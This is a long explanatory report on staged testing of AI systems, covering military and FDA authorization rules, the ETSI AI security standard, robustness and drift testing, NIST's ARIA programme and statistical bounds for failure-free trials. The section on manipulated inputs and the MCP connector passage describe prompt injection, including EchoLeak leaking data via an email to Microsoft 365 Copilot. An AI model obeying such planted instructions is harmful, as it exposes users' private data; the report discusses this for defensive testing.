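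For *incident response*, a two-person team needs to know who can disconnect the machine at the weekend, but it does not need a crisis committee. ETSI requires developers to create and test plans for incidents and recovery, and recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For the X-ray program, the hospital would need a version of the model it knew to be clean, and the radiologists would have to return to their usual order in the meantime.

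### Authorization to test and authorization to operate

The US military has separate approvals for testing a computer system and for relying on it. An *interim authorization to test* (IATT) is temporary permission to test a system in a real environment. An *authorization to operate* (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risks of running a system.

The U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024) lets officials grant a temporary authorization to test only if the test needs live data or an operational environment. Nobody may rely on the system for operations during that period. The authorization ends when the test does, or after 18 months at the latest. So an Army team could connect a program that spots damaged vehicle parts to live maintenance data, but mechanics could not use its findings to decide which trucks to repair.

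The process is also lighter. An official chooses the appropriate controls from those the Army considers critical for network connection, and relies on a security assessment that the Army's central assessor does not have to review. The system does not need a separate authority to connect, though the official responsible for the network can add conditions. The memorandum came about partly because unclear responsibilities had delayed tests.

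It is less clear how much lighter the security itself may be. A personal blog, *Interim Authority to Test (IATT) Process for the Army* (2019), summarises an older Army procedure in which teams had to satisfy every applicable control before live testing, except those they could test only in the live environment. This is weak evidence for current practice, but it suggests that the interim permission was not meant as a way around the controls. It mainly limits how long the system runs and what anyone may do with it. Under the 2024 memorandum, a full, independent operational test may require an ATO rather than interim permission if it takes place in the operational environment or on equipment already in service.

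The DoD's AI guide distinguishes the model from the computers around it, which it calls the *infrastructure layer*. DoD requires authorization for the infrastructure, including the machines on which developers train their models. The model needs only an assessment, whose results go into the infrastructure's file. This is almost the reverse of the research exclusions in the civilian codes. Military researchers may experiment freely with models, but only on authorized machines, even if they never intend to deploy the model.

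All military systems need a valid authorization before they begin operations. A team that has skipped steps or has too little evidence must list the gaps in a plan with dates for closing them, and it can receive only a limited authorization with conditions. When deciding how much risk to accept, officials may consider a system's maturity along with the mission and the sensitivity of the information. The guide sets no universal criteria for moving a model to the next stage, so developers must agree with the official on the criteria for each move.

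Treating the model as a component can let a change in risk go unreviewed, because adding a new model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization. This is sensible when a team replaces an image classifier with a slightly better one. But if the team replaces it with an agent that can run commands, the server's risk changes even though its hardware and network are the same. DoD says a system should get a new authorization when its risk changes, but someone has to notice the change, and the official has the final say.

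Prototypes that ignore these rules can be expensive to fix. CTTSO, a US government office that sponsors research on counter-terrorism technology, warns that a prototype that fails the security requirements may be refused authorization, which would prevent users from operating it until it was fixed. CTTSO therefore wants security work to start at the beginning of a project. It funds prototypes in order to hand them to users, so a large share of them presumably need authorization, and by the earlier arithmetic it is better to do the security work early.

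### Medical devices on trial and on sale

In the United States, a company may need an *investigational device exemption* (IDE) to test a device on patients before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for fewer security documents in an IDE application than in an application to sell the device. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025, sets out the current recommendations.

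| Document | Application to test on patients | Application to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Recommended | Recommended |
| Diagrams of the whole system, of possible harm to many patients, and of the update process | Recommended | Recommended |
| Diagrams of how people use the device's functions | Only for functions with safety risks | Recommended more widely |
| Information for patients and users | Security risks in the consent form, and general labelling | Fuller labelling |
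| Threat model and security risk assessment | Optional | Recommended |
| Security test results | Optional | Recommended |
| Assessment of known weaknesses and software support | Optional | Recommended |
| Plan for managing security after release | Optional | Recommended |

"Optional" means the FDA says a document "could be helpful to submit". The label refers to what the company sends to the regulator, so a company that leaves out its test results may still have tested the device.

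The threat model and test results are optional for a device entering a trial, even though an attack on an experimental heart implant could kill its wearer just as easily as an attack on a commercial one. The main difference is that a trial exposes a limited number of people. The consent form also has to warn them of the security risks.

FDA describes the shorter list as a balance between innovation and security. The choice of documents seems sensible, because they help the regulator judge how far one attack could spread, how quickly the company could repair the devices and what is inside them. They also cover features that would be hard to change late. Engineers can write a threat model after the trial, but they can't easily add an update mechanism to an implant that has no memory left for new software. The guidance advises companies to plan spare storage and processing power for future patches,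 keep the tools they used to build the original product, and prepare for a supplier going out of business.

A company that passes the lighter check may still face new security questions from the FDA when it applies to sell the device, partly because designs change and partly because security weakens over time. An operating system that was current when the trial began may be close to losing its maker's support when the trial ends.

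The amount of documentation the FDA expects depends on a device's stage and on its complexity, including how many connections it has. A device with a single USB port will probably need only one diagram of each main type, whereas one with wireless and cloud connections may need several.

Some security requirements also become legally binding when a manufacturer seeks to market a device. The guidance consists of recommendations, but section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires security information for connected "cyber devices". FDA says this requirement applies to five kinds of submission, all of them routes to market, and not to applications for the investigational device exemption.

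### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government code and the ETSI standard have no lighter tier for prototypes. They exclude only systems that academics build purely for research. The UK government submitted its voluntary code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard that December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse it.

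Both texts divide the same thirteen principles into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. These phases describe when the work takes place and do not set a lower standard for early versions. Some duties depend on release, such as security testing before a system reaches its operators or users. Others apply to any developer within scope, including threat analysis, an audit trail and separate development environments. Much of the standard would therefore apply to a company's X-ray prototype years before it reached a hospital, though possibly none of it would apply to a university's version.

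ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as covering the entire life cycle and everyone in the AI supply chain. That is true only of systems within the standard's scope, and those outside it often come from research. Suppose the university team built its program purely for publication, and two years later a hospital wants to use it. The program now falls within the standard, which requires records of where any public training data came from. If nobody kept them, the team would have to retrain the model on data it can trace or leave the records incomplete.

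The standard lets an operator use a poorly documented model or component if it can justify the decision in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. The operator must then assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the documentation with users. This keeps useful research from going to waste, but it leaves operators to deal with missing records that the researchers could have kept. It would take less work for researchers to keep a simple list of data sources and software versions, even when the standard doesn't apply to them.

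### Research software in regular use

Software often enters service without anyone deciding that it should. One example is Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI training and other heavy computing over many machines. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and Anyscale now maintains it. By default, anyone who could connect to a Ray cluster's job interface could run any code on the cluster without a password. This is convenient for a few colleagues on a private network, but some organisations connected their clusters to the open internet.

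Security researchers reported the missing password check as a vulnerability in 2023. Anyscale disputed this, saying it had long ago chosen to leave out authentication because Ray was supposed to run only inside a controlled network. It still planned to add authentication later as an extra layer. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed clusters for about seven months, stealing passwords and other credentials and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo reported thousands of exposed servers at that time and more than 230,000 in November 2025. An exposed server has not necessarily been breached, and Oligo sells security products, but the second figure suggests that the warnings in Ray's documentation had not reached many of its users.

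In a smaller case, the AI company Anthropic published demonstration connectors for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to tools and data. One let a model use SQLite, a type of database. In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported that this connector inserted outside text directly into database commands, so an attacker could add their own commands. The attacker could also store instructions in the database for an AI agent to read later and perhaps obey. Developers had copied the connector more than 5,000 times by then. Anthropic replied that it had already archived the code and did not plan to fix it.

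The maintainers have a reasonable point in both cases. People who give away research code can't supervise everyone who downloads it, and the maintainers had described the intended use. But a warning in the documentation is easily lost when someone copies the code into another product, and fixing the original would not automatically fix the copies. Because an unsafe default stays in place until somebody changes it, the maintainers could have made the safe setting the default, for example by having Ray refuse outside connections until its owner set a password.

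Teams that adopt such software can protect themselves before a field test by listing what its developers assumed about the network, users and inputs, and testing whether each assumption holds. For Ray, this would have meant trying to submit a job from a computer outside the organisation.

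## Which robustness requirements tighten at each stage?

Accuracy in the laboratory can be a poor guide to how well a system works for its users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three large language models (LLMs, the text-generating programs behind chatbots) on descriptions of ten medical situations. On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but members of the public who consulted them about the same situations did so less than 34.5% of the time.

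Developers look for such gaps with a sequence of robustness tests. The early tests are cheap and hold most conditions fixed, while later tests include more of the conditions found in real use. The table gives a possible sequence for the X-ray program, whose developers want to show that it misses at most one in fifty pneumonia cases.

| Test | When it usually starts | What the team measures | Possible pass criterion |
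|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Laboratory | Errors on cases kept out of training, overall and in the worst-served group | Misses at most 2% of pneumonias overall and 4% in any group |
| Corrupted or missing inputs | Laboratory | Accuracy kept on damaged images, and how many unusable ones the program rejects | Keeps 95% of its accuracy and rejects 99% of unusable images |
| New sites, devices and seasons | Late laboratory work and shadow mode | Drop in accuracy compared with the development hospital | A drop of at most two percentage points at each of two new hospitals |
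| Manipulated inputs | Before the field test | Share of attacks that succeed | No success in an agreed number of attempts by independent testers |
| The whole system with its users | Field test | Results of staff with the program, compared with staff alone | Pneumonia patients wait less, and no other group waits dangerously long |
| Drift | Deployment, with a baseline from shadow mode | Changes in inputs, scores and errors over time | An alert within a week, and a return to the usual reading order if misses exceed 3% |

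These criteria are illustrations, because each team has to derive its own from the harm a failure could cause. Official guidance often lists the tests but leaves developers to set the pass marks. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for military AI, covers natural and hostile changes to inputs, drift, poisoned data and human error, but it sets no pass marks.

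### Held-out data

Held-out data are examples that developers set aside before training and use only for testing. For the X-ray program, the basic measures are *sensitivity*, the share of pneumonia cases that it flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without pneumonia that it leaves unflagged. A team needs both, because a program that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity. The team should split the data by patient rather than by image. If the same patient has images in both the training and held-out data, the program may do well just by recognising that patient's ribs.

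An average can hide poor results for a minority. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups the team compares. If the program is right for 95% of 900 adults and 70% of 100 children, its overall accuracy is 92.5% but its worst-group accuracy is 70%. The team can calculate this only if somebody recorded which patients were children.

Results from small test sets also vary by chance. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well 11 language models advise patients on the urgency of their symptoms, has two closely matched test sets of about 135 rounds each. The scores of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 differed by 11.3 points between the sets, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 8.6 points. A developer with only one of these sets could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement.

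A larger set would reduce that problem, but held-out images still come from the same hospital, scanners and months as the training images. A program that relies on a quirk of that hospital will therefore pass.

### Corrupted and missing inputs

Developers can also damage the inputs on purpose. The X-ray team could blur the archived images, darken them or crop out part of a lung, and then divide the accuracy on the damaged images by the accuracy on the originals. If accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, the program has kept just under 94% of its original accuracy and fails the criterion in the table. The team should calculate this ratio separately for each kind of damage, since a good result on rotated images could otherwise offset a bad one on dark images.

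In a guidebook for military testers, the Department of Defense (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input.

Missing information is a particular problem with language models because they can write a plausible answer without it. The right response is often to ask a question or decline to answer. *PSEBench* (2026) tests this by having 15 models assess reports of healthcare safety incidents. Some open-source models scored in the 70s and 80s for reaching the right verdict but as low as 36.5% for detecting missing information. In *CARE-Bench*, models often advised non-urgent care when they should have asked for more information.

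People often describe their symptoms incompletely. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions that imitated real attempts at self-diagnosis. Expert and non-expert evaluators agreed that the answer was correct in only 31% of 94 cases. Testing with only complete cases would not reveal this weakness.

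### New sites, devices and seasons

The simplest measure of distribution shift is a subtraction:

drop = accuracy at the development site − accuracy at the new site

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. The chance that it would score a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than the other's, and the researchers showed that a program could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from. The pneumonia program could therefore do well in the laboratory partly by recognising the hospital system.

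A team with data from several hospitals can check for this before the program leaves the laboratory. With five hospitals, the team trains the program five times, each time leaving out a different hospital and testing on it. The largest of the five drops in performance is a better warning than the average. The same method works for scanners and seasons. For example, the team can train on images taken up to March and test on images from the following winter.

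Testing on archived images still misses some problems, because those are images that somebody took properly and thought worth keeping. Google found this with software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. In laboratory tests, its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of its use in 11 Thai clinics. The software rejected about a fifth of some 1,800 photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs it rejected might have to travel to a specialist, and slow internet connections caused further delays.

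The software was designed to be cautious, which is usually good, but a team that measures accuracy only on the images its software accepts can improve its score by rejecting more of them. If the Thai software caught 90% of the disease in the 79% of photographs it graded, and disease was equally common in the rest, it would have caught only about 71% of all the disease by itself. A pass criterion should therefore limit rejections as well as errors.

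Later results were much better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who reviewed the same patients' photographs found 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. Laboratory tests had predicted the software's accuracy on usable photographs but not how often clinics would produce them.

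### Deliberately manipulated inputs

Ordinary damage is random, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test cases that a program gets right under every change the test allows, such as altering each pixel by up to 1%. Suppose the X-ray program is right about 960 of 1,000 images, but testers find permitted changes that make it wrong about 300 of those 960. Its robust accuracy is then at most 66%. The true figure may be lower, because a better attacker might find changes that the testers missed.

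For language models, testers more often report the share of attacks that succeed. This figure means little without the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that anybody can query all day therefore needs a much stricter limit on the success rate per attempt than one that locks a user out after three suspicious requests.

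An AI agent may fail this test even if its answers look normal. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring an agent's actions along the way, including how often it breaks its constraints, as well as the final result. For example, an agent that books the right flight but forwards the user's passport to a stranger should fail.

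### Tests with the people who will use the system

To tell whether an AI system helps people, a team needs to compare people who have it with people who don't. Testing the AI system on its own too shows how much of its ability people fail to use. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that US defence officials want a test system that makes all of these comparisons, simulates failing networks and runs hostile prompts automatically.

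Bean and colleagues made the same comparisons with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

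The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time and participants who used them got right less than 44.2% of the time.

The transcripts show that information was lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the relevant information. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were not very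 good at picking out the correct ones.

Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

#### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for human participants. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of real users.

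GPT-4o then played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios. They were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar limit in draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the guidance, automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with answers that testers can check, but work less well when a person is part of the task.

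*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers the explanation that most medical benchmarks start with a finished case description, while a patient starts with a vague complaint and a doctor has to draw out the rest. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark with ready-made descriptions therefore skips the stage at which doctors do much of their diagnostic work.

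#### How far the result extends

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since. Their participants also only imagined having common illnesses. Newer models may be better at asking questions, though the *CARE-Bench* results suggest that many still don't ask enough. That benchmark involved no real patients, so it can't show how well the public would do with current models.

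A test's format can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this about consumer health AI. For instance, a test that accepts only multiple-choice answers penalises a model that would sensibly have asked a question first.

Other users have benefited a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical training may have helped the students describe the case and judge the suggestions. The cases were also hard, which left plenty of room for improvement, and in one, nobody in the control group got the diagnosis right.

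But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone did better than either. So the X-ray team can't assume that even an accurate program will help the hospital's radiologists. A user test's results apply to people like those who took part, so a hospital that later gives the program to junior doctors on night shifts should test it with them too.

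### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has tried to combine several of these tests in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels:

- *Model testing* uses prepared prompts to check whether an application can do what its developer claims.
- In *red-teaming*, people try to make the application break its rules.
- In *field testing*, people use the application as they ordinarily would.

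Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious ones. An application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot (a stand-in for protecting private information), plan meals around a person's diet, or give accurate travel advice. An application broke its rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

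NIST worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on the red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes an online event that enrolled 457 people and was open to any adult living in the United States. The event was meant to avoid a weakness of in-house red-teamers, who may be too similar to one another and may look mainly for the kinds of harm the developer already has in mind.

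NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the combinations of application and task. The scores run from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk). Trained annotators gave the scores in the first three columns after reading the conversations, and the last column comes from questionnaires the field testers filled in.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Field testers' own ratings |
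|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. Within each row, model testing was a poor guide to ordinary use. It made the travel adviser and the television guide look safer than they were in the field, and the meal planner look riskier, probably in part because the model tests used only three to eight prompts per task. The annotators also answered some extra questions about the red-teaming and field conversations, so comparisons within a row are also rough.

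NIST averages the annotators' and users' scores within each level, and in these examples the overall score is the worst of the three levels. Using the worst level is cautious, because averaging the meal planner's three levels would give about 4.2 instead of 6.30 and make its poor model-testing result easy to overlook. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains this structure, called a measurement tree. Greenberg and colleagues say that, without better ways to express uncertainty, the trees are more suitable for describing a system than for comparing it with others.

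The pilot also showed that it can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. The annotators made 741 initial judgements about whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445, and could not tell in the other 111. NIST also lists 267 calibrated judgements, of which 49 (18%) were violations. These figures pool different applications and kinds of test, so they are not a failure rate for any one product.

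According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at an ARIA event in October 2024, but the findings stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

NIST has since concentrated on helping others run their own evaluations. In August 2026 it released a draft method for designing customised evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and accepted public comments until 6 October. In September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style tests, according to its publication list. Neither document provides a certificate that a hospital could ask for, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for certification or oversight.

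### Monitoring for drift

Once a system is in service, its operators need to know whether the conditions of the earlier tests still hold. They can start by comparing current inputs or scores with a baseline, which they should collect in shadow mode, before the system has had any effect on its surroundings. One common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI). The operators sort the scores into bands and add up the following quantity over all of them, where *p* is a band's share in the baseline and *q* is its share now:

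PSI = sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose 70% of X-rays had low scores in shadow mode, 20% had medium scores and 10% had high scores, and the shares are now 55%, 25% and 20%. The population stability index for this shift is about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is serious, so this shift deserves a closer look. The cause isn't clear from the index alone. A winter wave of pneumonia could produce the same shift as a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy, but only the scanner would make the scores less reliable.

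To tell the two apart, the hospital needs enough confirmed diagnoses. A network with 960 pneumonia cases a week would expect to miss about 19 at the usual rate of 2%. If the rate doubled, it would miss about 38, well outside ordinary variation. A single department, like a 1% canary release, has so few cases that it could take months to notice the change. Small users of a product should therefore pool their error reports, probably through the supplier.

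### Should researchers test for robustness early?

Many researchers would object to starting these tests in the laboratory. Getting data from five hospitals takes an agreement with each one, and a team could spend months on these before learning whether its idea works. Strict pass marks could also end promising projects too soon, because a new method may start out less robust than the established one it could replace. Google's retinal software gives this objection some support, because it had serious difficulties in the Thai clinics, long after the first laboratory results, but still performed well in the later study.

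However, some weaknesses are very hard to repair late. If the X-ray archive doesn't show which scanner took each image, the team may never be able to work out how accurate its model is for each scanner. The team also can't collect last winter's images from a hospital that has deleted them. Basic design choices become hard to change too. In Bean and colleagues' study, part of the trouble was that a chat window leaves patients to decide what to mention. A company that had built its whole product around such a window might have to redesign the product, even if it could easily swap in a better model.

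A sensible compromise is to measure robustness early but set pass marks later. In the laboratory, the team would record the site, scanner, date and age group for every image, and run the tests that are easy to run without needing a particular score. Binding pass marks would apply from the gate before the field test, which is the first stage where mistakes can affect patients. Nobody seems to have compared projects that work this way with similar ones that don't, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but keeping the records takes little work.

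Developers can test a system with users before it is finished. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios, so wrong answers harmed nobody, and they suggest moving to more realistic conditions once a system succeeds in these. They paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more. A team with an early medical chatbot could run the same kind of test with 50 people to see whether they give the chatbot the information it needs.

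## How much testing justifies the next stage?

A gate often depends on a run of trials in which nothing went seriously wrong. Suppose the X-ray program has ranked about 300 patients in a supervised field test and has not dangerously delayed anyone's treatment. The hospital wants to know how often such a delay might happen in future and how many patients it can include in the next stage.

### The zero-failure bound

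Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, a run of 299 clean trials would happen just under 5% of the time. A team that sees such a run can therefore rule out failure rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For any other rate, the team needs

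*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this is roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

"95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If 90 of 100 prototypes fail on 1% of trials and the other ten never fail, about four or five of the bad ones would pass, along with all ten good ones, so nearly a third of those that passed would be bad.

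The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure. If it allows one failure, it needs 473 trials to rule out a 1% failure rate. A team that restarts after each failed test without changing anything will eventually get a run with no failures, even from a bad system. If the system fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such run in 14 separate tests of 299 trials is about even.

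The bound suits failures so rare that the team expects to see none. It is the wrong tool for the X-ray program's ordinary misses, because the developers accept one missed pneumonia in fifty and can estimate that rate directly from a large sample.

### How large can the next stage be?

After 299 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, a next stage of 1,000 uses would produce about ten failures on average, and one in twelve stages of that size would produce 15 or more. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, a stage of *m* uses could have up to about 3*m*/*n* expected failures.

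Supervision must be able to catch enough of these failures. If the second radiologist catches nine mistakes in ten, one patient in that stage might still wait dangerously long. Suppose the hospital will accept an average of 0.1 uncaught failures per 1,000 uses. It could keep the same radiologist and first run about 3,000 trials without a failure, or it could go ahead after 299 if it had supervision that caught 99% of failures. But the hospital would need separate evidence for the 99% figure, because a tired radiologist may overlook the same faint shadow as the program. Ten failures in one night, after a scanner fault, would also be much harder to catch than ten spread over a year.

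### 275 million miles

The best-known use of the bound is for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) took the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and treated each mile as a trial. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, not just bound it, they would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

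Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Police reports recorded 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough for either. In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes for this reason, arguing that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. By his reading of the RAND graph, 100 cars could drive enough miles in a year. But driverless crashes may not be fatal as often as crashes involving human drivers. A simple count of crashes would also not capture what happens after a collision, when the Cruise taxi made its accident worse.

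Cars and roads also change during 12 years of testing, so 275 million miles is a best case. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list exchange, defends the calculation as a check on exaggerated claims, because a company that would have too few miles even if cars and roads stayed the same also has too few in practice.

Aviation has an even stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this through testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators still certify aircraft, and the safety record suggests they are right to, so most of their confidence must come from something other than failure-free test hours.

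### Adding what the developers already know

If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby stress this condition because developers normally know more, having reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps added an emergency brake simple enough to check thoroughly.

Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it after the trials. A full prior covers every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one in that much detail, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve. If the trials then produce no failures, much of the final confidence may come from the shape of the curve.

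*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Of the priors that fit that statement, the calculation then uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the 275 million miles. Let θ be the prior confidence that a car meets an ambitious target ε, and let *p* be the human death rate that it has to beat. In the worst case, a car that meets the target does so only just, and any other car is only just worse than a human. The number of clean miles needed for a 95% probability of beating *p* is then

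*n* = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − ε)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. If the developers are 90% confident that their cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million, far more than in the original calculation. So the method can reduce the amount of testing, but only for a team with good reasons to expect success.

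### Building confidence from safe operation

Even 69 million miles is a lot to drive before the first sale. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests starting with the more modest claim that a system will probably have no mishap over a limited period. Operating without a mishap during that period then supports the same claim about a longer one.

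Their prior is a single number, the probability *P* that the design contains no dangerous fault, so that it will never cause a mishap. They assume nothing about how often a faulty design would fail. Let *x* be the unknown chance that a faulty system would have come through its past operation cleanly. If the next period is *k* times as long as the past one, a faulty system has a chance of *x*ᵏ⁺¹ of coming through both. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a mishap in the next period is

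(1 − *P*)(*x* − *x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

The assessor uses the value of *x* that makes this largest. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have shown up already, and one that causes them very rarely will probably stay hidden longer, so the worst case lies in between. For *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the worst case is an *x* of about 0.7, which gives a 6% chance of a mishap. A clean year therefore gives 94% confidence that the next five years of the same operation will also be clean.

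Bishop and colleagues list the prior that an assessor needs for each combination of confidence and expansion:

| Next period, as a multiple of past operation | Prior for 90% confidence | Prior for 95% confidence | Prior for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the prior is almost as high as the confidence it supports, because a short trial provides almost no evidence about a period a hundred times as long.

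#### A worked example

A company has a prior of 0.80 for its self-driving test cars and wants 90% confidence of no mishap at each step. The table gives a multiple of 3. The company runs one car for a month without a mishap, which supports three more vehicle-months, so it runs three cars in the second month. It then has four clean vehicle-months, which support 12 more, so it can run nine cars in the third month. After that month it has 13 clean vehicle-months, which support another 39. The nine cars could therefore run for a little over four more months before the company had to recalculate. It would have to recalculate sooner if it wanted to add cars.

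The risk in the first month could be as high as 20%, because with no past operation the estimate depends entirely on the prior. The total risk across all stages is also at most 20%, because there is an 80% chance that no dangerous fault exists. In practice, nobody would claim an 80% chance that a self-driving car is perfect, so Bishop and colleagues assume 80% confidence that its accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. A rate that low adds no more than about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so they treat it as zero for that period only.

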